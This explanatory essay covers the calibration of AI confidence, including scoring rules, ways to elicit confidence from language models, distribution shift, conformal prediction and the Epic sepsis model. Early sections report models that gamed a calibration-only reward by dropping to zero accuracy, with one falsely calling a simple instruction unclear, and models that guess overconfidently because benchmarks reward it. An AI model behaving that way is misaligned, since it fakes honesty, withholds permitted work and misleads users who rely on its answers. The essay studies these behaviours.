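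The Brier score is the average squared difference between a source's stated confidence in each claim and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. A claim made with 90% confidence scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. The source in the example scores 0.245, barely better than the 0.25 it would have scored by stating 50% confidence every time. If it had stated 65% every time, matching its overall accuracy, it would have scored about 0.228.

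### Calibration and discrimination

A source that is right 65% of the time and always states 65% confidence has an ECE of zero, but its stated confidence doesn't help anyone decide which claims to believe. Similarly, if 5% of moles are melanomas, a program that tells every patient her mole has a 5% chance of being melanoma is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding who needs a biopsy. Its Brier score is 0.0475, which looks excellent only because melanoma is rare, so Brier scores can be compared only when they are calculated on the same cases.

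The program lacks discrimination, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones or, for a classifier, melanomas from harmless moles. The usual measure is AUROC. For a chatbot, this is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 means every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

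Poor calibration is the easier of the two faults to repair. Anyone with the track record of the source in the example can read its "90%" as 70%, which lowers the ECE to zero and the Brier score to 0.225. Statisticians make similar corrections by fitting a curve to cases with known answers. This doesn't help with the program that outputs 5% for everyone, because it gives melanomas and harmless moles the same number.

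Calibration error is also a poor guide to how often a source is right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, point out that a model could answer every question wrongly, state 0% confidence each time, and have no calibration error. Something close to this happens in training. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) describes a model that began with 9% accuracy. When it was rewarded only for well-matched confidence, its accuracy fell to zero and its ECE fell nearly to zero. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Before Answering*, saw a similar collapse. After a round of training on confidence alone, their model stated 0.5% confidence on a simple trigonometry exercise and claimed that the instruction was unclear.

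### Getting a confidence figure from a language model

A skin classifier's output is already a probability. A chatbot's output is text, and researchers have several ways of attaching a number to it.

The most direct way to measure a language model's confidence is to use the probability it assigns to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). On a multiple-choice question, for example, this gives the probability of "B". According to a chart that Kalai and colleagues reprint, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated by this measure after its initial training on text, but less so after reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards preferred answers. Longer answers are harder to score because the model may split its probability between phrasings such as "It is a melanoma" and "This looks like melanoma". A low probability can therefore reflect a choice of wording rather than doubt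 about the diagnosis. Chat windows also don't usually display these probabilities.

A variant asks the model whether its own answer is correct and uses the probability of the word "True" as its confidence. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (Hedna, Strich and colleagues, 2026) compared this self-check with stated confidence on 2,000 questions. For a Llama model with 3 billion parameters (the usual measure of model size), the self-check was only slightly better, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.161 against 0.170 for stated confidence. Models tend to affirm whatever answer they are shown. When the team also ran the check on rival answers and compared the results, the error fell to 0.065, so most of the improvement seems to come from including the rival answers.

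The next method is to ask the same question many times and see how often the answers agree in meaning. If 18 of 20 runs give the same diagnosis, the confidence is 90%. This method requires no access to the model's internals, so a patient could try it in fresh conversations. But Hedna and colleagues note that it fails when a model makes the same mistake every time. This is Goldman's problem of the leader and the follower.

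Finally, one can ask the model how sure it is. It may answer with a number or with words such as "probably", which are vaguer because different readers attach different probabilities to the same phrase. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats a hedge as a spread of probabilities. Its method corrects the average of that spread against known results, then rewrites the answer with a hedge that matches the corrected average. This improved calibration by up to 58% on open models with 7 to 31 billion parameters.

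Li and colleagues compared stated confidence with agreement in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. They had trained one version of the model to state its confidence after answering and another to state it before.

| Method | AUROC, maths | AUROC, code | AUROC, factual questions | Tokens needed, factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between repeated answers | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 1,685 |
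| Confidence stated after the answer | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 122 |
| Confidence stated before the answer | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 10 |

No method of estimating confidence is best for every use. Agreement among a model's repeated answers best separates right from wrong on factual questions, but it takes over a hundred times as much text as a confidence figure stated in advance. A hospital's software can use the advance figure to send a hard case to a doctor before the model writes an answer.

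### Overconfidence, and training that reduces it

Without special training, small models' stated confidence is a very poor guide to their accuracy. The smallest model in the study by Li and colleagues, with 1.5 billion parameters, got 14% of maths problems right with an ECE of 0.77, which suggests that it typically claimed to be about 90% sure. The 7-billion version got 44% right, with an ECE of 0.52. Their stated confidence also did little to separate right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC was at most 0.63 at every size, so a hearer could not have corrected the problem by reading "90%" as something lower. Training for accuracy alone made little difference to the larger model's ECE.

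Li and colleagues then rewarded honest confidence. For each question the model writes a batch of answers, each preceded by a confidence figure, and the training program works out what share of the batch is right. It penalises each figure by its squared distance from that share, while a separate reward for correctness applies only to the answer. Keeping the rewards apart removes the incentive to refuse. The 3-billion model's ECE fell from 0.54 to 0.09 on maths. On factual questions, which played no part in the training, it fell from 0.66 to 0.14. On code it barely moved, from 0.30 to 0.28, so the lesson doesn't carry over to every new subject. (How confidence holds up on unfamiliar cases is a matter for the section on training distributions.)

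Hedna and colleagues improved calibration without an answer key. Their method moves a model's stated confidence towards its self-check whenever the type of question changes, and it cut the expected calibration error of four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters by 56–78%. They chose those four because the self-check was already better calibrated than the stated confidence, so the result may not hold for other models. Further training can also undo good calibration. When Xie and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on science questions, its calibration error was lowest early on and then rose, while accuracy hardly improved.

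All of these models are far smaller than the ones behind the leading chatbots, so the results can't show how well calibrated the larger models are. The nearest evidence comes from Kalai and colleagues (2026), who gave 4,326 short factual questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 in February 2026 and told the models how each answer would be scored. When a wrong answer lost three or nine times as many points as a right one gained, all four had negative total scores. They would have scored higher by answering "I don't know" to everything. The models were clearly overconfident, judging by which questions they chose to answer rather than by any percentages they stated. Newer models have since replaced all four.

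### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues trace the problem to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns to predict text containing some facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, which can't be worked out from other people's birthdays. They prove that, under idealised conditions, the share of such facts the model gets wrong after this stage will be at least roughly the share that appeared only once in its training text. If 20% of the birthdays appeared once, it should get about 20% or more wrong. Capital cities, by contrast, appear over and over, and models rarely get them wrong. The proof's reasoning goes back to Alan Turing's idea that the number of things you have seen exactly once is a guide to how many you haven't seen at all.

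A calibrated model can still give a specific answer without showing how uncertain it is. For example, a model with no information about someone's birthday may reasonably assign each date a probability of 1 in 365, then print one date without the probability.

Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most tests discourage it. Suppose a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn zero. A model with probability p of being right earns p points on average by answering and none by abstaining, so answering gives it a better expected score however small p is. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten influential benchmarks scored answers this way. The tenth gave some credit for "I don't know", though possibly less than for a fair answer containing made-up facts.

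Their remedy is a penalty. Choose a confidence threshold t, and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer while "I don't know" still earns zero. The expected score from answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints it as 2.) A model that is 80% likely to be right expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2 points and should answer. At 70% it expects 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 and should abstain, and at exactly 75% it makes no difference.

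The ranking of two OpenAI models depends on how errors are scored. On the 4,326 questions, o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and almost never abstained. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and only 20.8% wrong, because it left the rest unanswered. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, but if each error loses a point, it scores about −56 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini scores about −5. When the instructions said that errors carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini also guessed, and its accuracy was slightly higher than o4-mini's.

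The theory proves that guessing raises a model's expected score under such scoring, but not that developers act on this incentive. In the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tested a simple fix in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers conflict. GPT-5's wrong answers fell from about 44% of questions to 14%, but its accuracy also fell, from 49% to 42%. A company that adopted the fix would therefore rank lower on leaderboards based on accuracy.

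### What has changed in tests and models

In November 2025 the testing firm Artificial Analysis launched a benchmark that takes up this argument. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which cites Kalai and colleagues, gives +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention, so answering raises a model's expected score only if its chance of being right is above 50%. Total scores run from −100 to 100. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that only four of 40 models scored above zero, led by Gemini 3 Pro at 13. GPT-6 Astra later scored 44 on the same version of the test, according to the *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard.

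Artificial Analysis removed the easiest questions from its *AA-Omniscience* benchmark in October 2026, so newer scores aren't comparable with earlier ones. On v1.1, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 67 points and 79% accuracy. The difference between those figures implies that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly and gave no full answer to about 9%. Its high score therefore comes mostly from answering many questions correctly. Of the questions it didn't get right, it answered more than half wrongly instead of abstaining, compared with 4% for Gemini 4 Carbon.

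A low share isn't enough by itself. LFM3-1.7B, a model with only 1.7 billion parameters, manages 8%, presumably by declining almost every question it can't answer, and there must be many of those. Like the program that says 5% to everyone, it shows that a source can avoid error by telling its hearers very little, so hearers need to see both how accurate a source is and how often it abstains.

Training has moved in the same direction. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that a moderate reward for "I don't know" reduced wrong answers without badly hurting performance, particularly in the larger models tested. But a fixed reward sets a single confidence threshold, and a quiz player and a patient need different ones. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) instead trains one model to follow whatever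 threshold the request states. A patient can already write "answer only if you are more than 90% sure", and the four models of early 2026 abstained more when the stated threshold was higher. They still answered far too often, so an answer doesn't prove that the model met her condition.

### What a hearer may infer from a confidence figure

If the chatbot says it is 90% sure that the mole is harmless, the patient is justified in being 90% confident only if somebody has checked that such claims are right about 90% of the time. The check must cover the same version of the system and cases like hers. It must also get the confidence figure in the same way, because a model's token probabilities may be well calibrated even when the percentages it writes in a chat are not. Even if 90 out of 100 such claims were right, the true rate could be anywhere from about 83% to 94%.

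If the check shows that claims the source stated with 90% confidence were right 70% of the time, she should be 70% confident in the claim. If nobody has checked, the stated confidence is itself an unverified claim from the same source, and the results from small models suggest that answers given with higher confidence may not even be more likely to be right. Such checks are rare in medicine. Hedna and colleagues cite a review of 519 studies of language models in healthcare, of which 95.4% measured accuracy and only 1.2% measured calibration.

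The program that gives everyone a 5% chance of melanoma and a good classifier that gives this patient's mole 40% can both be perfectly calibrated. The patient should go by the classifier, because only its figure uses information about her mole. She shouldn't average the two figures or adjust the 40% for the rarity of melanoma, since a figure calibrated on patients like her already accounts for that rarity.

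She also has to decide how much confidence is enough. A calibrated 90% that the mole is harmless leaves a 10% chance of melanoma, which most people would think worth a biopsy. If she considers a false all-clear 99 times as bad as a correct one is good, the penalty formula puts her threshold at 99%. A chatbot that answers whenever it is more likely right than wrong will reassure her at any confidence above 50%.

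## How trust should depend on the training distribution

A system's confidence and accuracy figures apply to a patient only as far as her case resembles the cases used to check them. Suppose the skin classifier correctly classifies 95% of the moles in its maker's test. That average could combine 98% accuracy on ordinary moles, which made up nine-tenths of the test, with 68% accuracy on moles on palms and soles, which made up the rest. At a clinic where 60% of the moles are on palms and soles, the same program's accuracy would be 0.4 × 98% + 0.6 × 68% = 80%. A patient with a mole on her sole should expect 68% accuracy, whether the overall figure is 95% or 80%.

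The training distribution, meaning the range and frequency of cases a program learned from, affects the program's accuracy. A hearer's reason to believe the program depends on its validated domain, meaning the kinds of case on which somebody has measured that accuracy. The two nearly coincide for the skin classifier, because developers usually take the test photographs from the same collection as the training photographs. A chatbot has learned from text on almost every subject, but testers have measured its accuracy on only some of those subjects.

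### Three kinds of shift

Covariate shift is a change in the inputs, such as phone photographs when the test used a clinic's camera, or patients with darker skin than most people in the test. The relation between appearance and disease stays the same, but images like these were rare or absent in the program's training.

Label shift is a change in how common each answer is. Because of it, a program's melanoma alarm deserves more belief at a specialist clinic than elsewhere, even though melanomas look the same in both places and the program recognises them equally well. With 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, an alarm is right 69% of the time at a clinic where 20% of moles are melanomas, but only 8% of the time at one where 1% are.

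Label shift also makes calibrated probabilities inaccurate, but anyone who knows both disease rates can correct them. They convert the program's probability to odds, multiply by the new odds of disease, and divide by the old odds. For example, a 40% chance of melanoma, calibrated at the first clinic, is odds of 2 to 3. The odds of melanoma are 1 to 4 at the first clinic and 1 to 99 at the second, so the corrected probability is about 2.6%.

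In concept shift, the right answer for the same input changes. The pneumonia model that associated asthma with a low risk of death was trained on data from hospitals that sent asthmatics straight to intensive care. In a hospital that stopped doing so, a patient with an identical medical record would face a much higher risk. A change in the reference standard has a similar effect. If pathologists adopt a stricter definition of melanoma, some photographed lesions that used to count as melanomas no longer do.

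### The break-even point

Suppose a system is right 95% of the time inside its validated domain and 60% outside it, while an expert is right 85% of the time everywhere. The patient must follow one of them and doesn't know whether her case lies inside. If q is the chance that it lies outside, the system's expected accuracy is

0.95 × (1 − q) + 0.60 × q = 0.95 − 0.35q

The system's expected accuracy is higher than the expert's 0.85 only while q, the chance that the question falls outside the system's domain, is below 0.10/0.35, or about 29%. In general, the break-even chance is the system's lead over the expert inside the domain divided by the system's drop in accuracy outside it.

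Against an expert who is right 93% of the time, the system's lead is small, so deferring to it improves accuracy only while q is below about 6%. Against the original 85% expert, the break-even point rises to 67% if the system is still right 80% of the time outside its domain. Experts can also be less accurate outside their own domains. If the 85% expert instead falls to 75% on the unfamiliar cases, the break-even point is 40%.

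Accuracy gives equal weight to a missed melanoma and a needless biopsy. A patient who mainly fears a missed melanoma can use sensitivities in the same formula instead of accuracies.

Knowing which cases lie outside the training distribution would help a great deal. If 20% of cases do, the system alone is right 88% of the time and the expert 85%. A clinic that always sent those cases to the expert and the rest to the system would be right 93% of the time.

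### Conformal prediction

A developer can attach a guarantee to a classifier without knowing how accurate it is on each kind of case. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, replaces the single diagnosis with a list, and ensures that the lists contain the right diagnosis at a chosen rate, such as 90%. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, set out the standard recipe. For a skin classifier that chooses among several diagnoses, it would go as follows:

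1. Collect 500 photographs with known diagnoses that played no part in training.
2. Score each photograph as 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct diagnosis. A high score means the classifier was badly wrong.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the 451st as the threshold. The position is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where n is the number of photographs and α is the tolerated rate of misses. Here it is 501 × 0.9 = 450.9.
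4. For a new patient, list every diagnosis whose score is no higher than the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.85, the list includes every diagnosis that the classifier gives at least a 15% probability. If a patient's mole gets 70% for harmless, 22% for melanoma and 8% for something else, the list would be "harmless or melanoma".

The chance that the list contains the right diagnosis is at least 1 − α and at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), here between 90% and 90.2%. The proof assumes that the 501 cases are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. The new patient's score is then equally likely to take any of the 501 places in the ranking, so the chance that it falls in the first 451 is 451/501, just over 90%. The guarantee holds however poor the classifier is, but a poor classifier produces longer and less useful lists.

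The guarantee is an average over patients, so it can hold even when the lists are wrong for an entire group. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a population in which 90% of people belong to group A and 10% to group B. Lists that are always right for A and always wrong for B are right 90% of the time. Similarly, if 5% of moles are melanomas, lists that always include "harmless" and never include "melanoma" satisfy a 90% guarantee while missing every melanoma. A developer can prevent this by setting a separate threshold for melanomas, or for each group of patients, but each threshold needs its own cases with known answers.

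Developers can't keep subdividing until every patient has her own guarantee. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) explains that a method that assumes nothing about the data can't ensure 90% coverage for each individual case, except by giving prediction ranges of infinite average length. Intuitively, no past patient was exactly like this one, so developers have no identical cases to count. A patient whose list contains only "harmless" therefore can't conclude that she has a 90% chance of being well. Lists that name only one diagnosis could be wrong more often than longer lists.

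### What reweighting can repair

If the new patient isn't exchangeable with the 500, the guarantee no longer holds. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) tested the effect of such a mismatch in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, using 1,503 NASA records of wing-section noise. Intervals designed to contain the true noise level 90% of the time did so for 90.2% of ordinary test points. When the team resampled the test points to favour certain values of two inputs, that share fell to 82.2%.

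Weighting each calibration case restored coverage to 90.8%. A case's weight is the probability of such an input among the new cases divided by its probability among the old ones. Suppose 450 of the 500 skin photographs show light skin and 50 show dark skin, and a new clinic's patients are evenly split. Each light-skin photograph then gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, and each dark-skin photograph 0.5/0.1, or 5.

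Weighting makes the estimate less precise, because a few heavily weighted cases now largely determine it. A common formula for the effective number of cases divides the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of the squared weights. Here it gives 180, so the 500 photographs yield an estimate about as precise as 180 equally weighted ones would.

Tibshirani and colleagues knew the correct weights because they had created the shift themselves. A hospital has to estimate them using many photographs from the new clinic, though these don't need diagnoses. Weighting also requires some overlap. If none of the 500 photographs shows dark skin, there are no such examples to give more weight. Weighting works for covariate shift only because the relation between photograph and diagnosis hasn't changed. Developers can correct for label shift in a similar way if they know how common each diagnosis has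 become. After a concept shift, the old answers are wrong for the new setting, so developers have to collect new ones.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Someone first has to notice the shift, and a patient can hardly do so from her own photograph. Developers have therefore tried to make programs flag inputs unlike their training data. Some methods flag an input when the classifier has low confidence in its answer. Others flag an image when the internal features the classifier computes from it are far from those of the training images.

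In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that methods based on a classifier's uncertainty and methods based on its learned features both measure something other than unfamiliarity. A mole on the border between harmless and malignant makes a classifier unsure, even if the training set contained hundreds like it. A classifier also learns only the features that separate the diagnoses it was trained on, so a disease absent from its training may look ordinary on those features. The team found that larger models and more data don't remove the problem, and that models of how probable an input is have fundamental limits of their own.

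Classifiers can give high-confidence answers even when none of their options is right. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers to recognise handwritten digits and then tested them on pictures of letters. Most of the methods they tested gave high-confidence answers.

An imperfect detector can still be useful if enough cases lie outside the system's domain. Suppose the system described earlier, which is right 95% of the time inside its domain and 60% outside, is paired with a detector that flags 80% of outside cases and 10% of inside ones. If 20% of cases lie outside, two-thirds of flagged cases are outside, compared with 5% of the rest, and sending the flagged cases to the 85% expert raises overall accuracy to 91%. But if 2% of cases lie outside, only 14% of flagged cases do. The expert is more accurate than the system on flagged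 cases only when more than 29% of them are outside, so here the patient would do better to follow the system even on flagged cases.

No detector that looks only at inputs can catch a pure concept shift, because the inputs haven't changed.

### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals have already relied on a program under conditions its maker had not tested. In 2018, Epic Systems, a medical-records software company, released a model that scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the model. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

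Researchers at the University of Michigan then tested the sepsis model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital and found an AUROC of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021). The model raised an alarm for 18% of patients but still missed 67% of those with sepsis. Only 12% of its alarms were correct.

The reference standard had changed too, so different patients may not explain the whole drop. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, who worked on the study, explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset by when doctors intervened. A model can do well on that test by detecting signs that doctors are already worried, which is a different task from giving the early warnings that a hospital bought it for. The Michigan team used a definition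 closer to the one that federal agencies use, and excluded scores produced after a doctor had acted. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, and that the two sides differed over the definition and timing of sepsis.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests in which the first version scored from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

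Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tracked its performance over 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, all of which had adjusted the model beforehand. To compare the health systems, the team chose an alarm threshold for each that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

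| Health system | Sepsis among patients scored | AUROC | Score needed for an alarm | Alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The model distinguished septic patients from others best at MetroHealth, but a smaller share of its alarms were correct there than in Oregon, because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth. The hospitals' thresholds differ even more. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, its alarms would catch fewer than 60% of cases. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model does better with infections patients already have when they arrive than with those that begin in hospital, and that large referral centres have more complicated patients.

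This time the developer's own figures, 0.83 to 0.86, held up reasonably well, perhaps partly because the definitions of sepsis matched. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* notes that the second version was trained on a consensus definition, Sepsis-3, and Wong and colleagues scored it against the same criteria. They advise each hospital to test the model on its own patients, which is sensible given how much the results varied even after local adjustment.

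### Confidence under shift

Unfamiliar cases would do less harm if a system's confidence fell along with its accuracy. In 2019 Ovadia and colleagues tested this on image classifiers by distorting photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five levels of severity. Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the distortion grew. Temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides a model's raw scores by a single number before turning them into probabilities, worked well on undistorted images, but its calibration error rose sharply on heavily distorted ones. Ensembles, which average several separately trained models, performed best on distorted images, and five models gave most of the benefit.

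Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) say in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* that a temperature, a number used to adjust a language model's confidence, often doesn't transfer from the domain it was fitted in to another. One reason may be that models are overconfident on some tests and underconfident on others. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and Bien (2026) found that the commercial models they tested were most overconfident on hard tests and substantially underconfident on easy ones. A single temperature that lowers confidence everywhere would reduce the overconfidence but worsen the underconfidence.

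Training a model to state its confidence well carries over better to other subjects, but only partly. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on maths problems to state its confidence before and after reasoning, then tested it on maths and on three sets of questions from other subjects. The calibration errors below are expected calibration errors (ECEs), and the AUROC is for the trained model.

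| Test | Accuracy | Error before training | Error after training | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, as in training | 78% | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.81 |
| TriviaQA, general knowledge | 63% | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.81 |
| GPQA, advanced science | 38% | 0.42 | 0.09 | 0.59 |
| SimpleQA, obscure facts | 5% | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.67 |

The error fell on every test, so the benefit clearly wasn't limited to maths. But someone who had seen only the maths result would expect an error of 0.03, and the error on obscure facts was ten times as large. On advanced science, the stated figures were roughly right on average but did little to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

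On unfamiliar material, a system's confidence may hold up better than a more accurate system's. *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition Under Domain Shift* (2026) compared two models that find names in financial text. The specialised model's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones very well on familiar text, with an AUROC of 0.92, but this fell to about 0.62 on news and tweets. A small generative model was weaker at the task, but its AUROC fell only from 0.80 to about 0.70. Among repeated answers from the generative model, greater agreement usually indicates greater reliability, but on unfamiliar text this pattern reversed at the highest levels of agreement.

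The result that matters most for the patient comes from a medical study, *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (She, Deng and colleagues, 2026), which tested the open model Qwen2.5-32B on 500 questions from each of three tests. On American licensing-exam questions, the model got 72% right, and its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.78. On a broader set of health and biology questions, it got 81% right, with an AUROC of 0.89. On specialist questions with ten options each, it got only 15% right, and its AUROC was 0.506, barely better than chance.

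The team tested five measures of confidence on 200 of the specialist questions. The best, agreement among repeated answers, scored only 0.52, little better than chance, because the model tended to repeat the same mistake. The model's stated confidence scored 0.39, so it was, if anything, more confident when it was wrong. Five corrections also failed, including one that reweighted questions by their resemblance to the licensing exam. The reweighting detected that the specialist questions were different but didn't predict which ones the model would get right.

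Some of this failure was unavoidable. A model that guesses among ten options will be right 10% of the time. If this one knew about 5% of the answers and guessed the rest, nearly two-thirds of its correct answers were lucky guesses, and its AUROC would have been only about 0.68 even if its confidence had perfectly separated the answers it knew from its guesses. The specialist test also differed from the others in difficulty, subject and number of options, so we can't tell from the study which difference caused the failure.

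Results from five much larger models make luck a less convincing explanation. These models got between 31% and 58% of the specialist questions right, but the AUROC of their stated confidence ranged only from 0.41 to 0.61. It is harder to say how far this fell from their AUROC on familiar questions. One of the five got 96% of 200 licensing-exam questions right, which leaves only eight wrong answers for judging its confidence on that exam. The safest reading is that a doctor has little reason to rely on a model's confidence in a specialist case just because its confidence was reliable on exam questions.

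### General models and uneven skill

The maker of a skin classifier can describe its training photographs, but a patient who asks a chatbot about a mole can't look up how many discussions of moles like hers the model learned from. Companies that build leading chatbots seldom disclose their training text in any detail, and a full list would be too long to be much use to her.

Training after the initial stage makes the original text an even poorer guide to a model's reliability, because it can change the model's answers and, as with GPT-4, worsen its calibration. A description of the model's data would therefore have to cover the raters and automatic checks used in this later training as well as the text, and a company may repeat the training several times a year.

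Skill in one area predicts skill in another less well than people expect. The 7-billion-parameter model in *CALIBER* solved 78% of its maths problems but answered only 5% of the obscure factual questions. In the medical study, two of the large models, GLM-5.1 and Qwen3.7-Plus, got 190 and 189 of the 200 licensing exam questions right. They scored 45% and 57.5% on the specialist questions, so a hospital that chose between them by exam score would have picked the model that did worse on specialist questions.

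People are likely to predict gaps in a chatbot's abilities badly, because they expect its skills to go together as a doctor's do, and because its answers show no hesitation on subjects it handles poorly. A few impressive answers about one illness may therefore raise a patient's trust in its answers about another far more than they should.

### What a hearer can go by

Since the patient can't inspect the training distribution, she needs other signs of whether her case lies outside the validated domain. The best sign is a description of how the system was tested, which a useful certificate would include. A hospital can do better by scoring the system on recent cases of the hospital's own. For a factual question, it helps to consider how much people have written about the subject. A model is most likely to be wrong about facts that appeared only once in its training text, so claims about a rare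 disease or a small town's clinic hours call for more caution than claims about the symptoms of flu. Claims about anything that changed after the model's training ended need a source.

A patient who asks a model the same question several times should take disagreement among its answers as a warning, but should not take agreement as reassurance. If ten fresh conversations produce three different diagnoses, at least some of them are wrong. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) tested nine open models on maths and general questions. Agreement across 100 further answers separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.84, against 0.64 for stated confidence. But agreement was nearly useless on the specialist medical questions.

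Looking things up is often a better response to doubt than asking the model how sure it is. In the medical study, giving Qwen2.5-32B relevant documents for every specialist question raised its accuracy from 15% to 26%. Using its confidence to decide when to look things up produced almost none of that gain. But on the health and biology questions, the documents slightly lowered its accuracy. She and colleagues recommend looking things up by default, and using confidence to decide only in validated domains.

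These signs won't give the patient the exact value of q, but she may not need it. If the classifier's test included no phone photographs and few people with skin like hers, the chance that her case lies outside is probably well above 29%, and given the figures in the central example, she should follow the dermatologist. If the test covered both, and the hospital has checked the current version on its own patients, that chance is probably well below 29%.

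### Whether broad training makes domains obsolete

One objection is that nothing falls outside the training distribution of a model that has learned from most of what people have written. On this view, the idea of a domain made sense for classifiers trained only on photographs of skin, but it makes little sense for a system that can discuss dermatology, tax law and Hungarian verse in one conversation.

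Broad training seems to make accuracy fall less sharply outside tested areas. The large models in the medical study had no reported special training for that test, yet scored three to six times what guessing would give. A model that learned calibration on maths also became better calibrated on trivia. A smaller drop in accuracy raises the break-even point. When accuracy outside the tested areas was 80% instead of 60%, the patient could tolerate a 67% chance of being outside them.

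Broad training removes the sharp boundary between subjects a system was trained on and subjects it wasn't. A training distribution has frequencies as well as a range, so a subject that appears twice in a trillion words is within the range but still unfamiliar. Some relevant facts, such as which patients a particular hospital sends to intensive care, appear nowhere in the training text, and others have changed since training. Even with broad training, an average score doesn't measure reliability on each question. The same large models answered 87% to 96% of medical licensing-exam questions correctly, but 31% to 58% of specialist medical questions.

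For a general model, it is better to ask how accurate this version has been on similar questions than whether a question falls inside or outside the training distribution. The break-even calculation still applies. A hearer who must choose between the system and an expert should follow the system when its expected accuracy on such questions exceeds the expert's. If nobody has measured the system's accuracy on them, she should be much less sure that it does.

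## How much weight to give a system that outperforms experts

Suppose a specialist clinic, where half the moles examined are melanomas, has tested the skin classifier on its patients and found it right 90% of the time. The clinic's dermatologists are right 80% of the time. A patient who could consult only the classifier or one dermatologist should choose the classifier, but she usually has more than one verdict. Two dermatologists may have examined her mole and disagreed with the classifier, and she may remember something about the mole that a photograph doesn't show. She has to decide whether to rely on the classifier alone or weigh its verdict with the other evidence.

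Philosophers discuss this problem under the name of epistemic authority. *Epistemic Authority* (Jäger 2022) describes an authority as a source in a substantially better position than the hearer to reach the truth in some field. A small lead isn't enough, so a source that is right 80% of the time wouldn't normally be an authority for someone who is right 78% of the time.

### Whether an AI system can be an authority

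On the standard view, an authority knows or understands far more about its field than a novice does. One argument against AI authorities is that language models have no beliefs, so they can't know or understand anything and therefore can't be authorities. The philosopher Rico Hauswald considered this argument in 2025 and noted that people nonetheless relate to chatbots much as novices relate to experts. According to Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, Hauswald saw three possible responses: deny that chatbots are authorities, grant that they have beliefs, or change the definition of authority. He chose the third. On his account, deferring to a chatbot means treating its outputs as signs of the truth strong enough to justify believing what they state. Outputs can serve this purpose if they are reliably connected with the truth.

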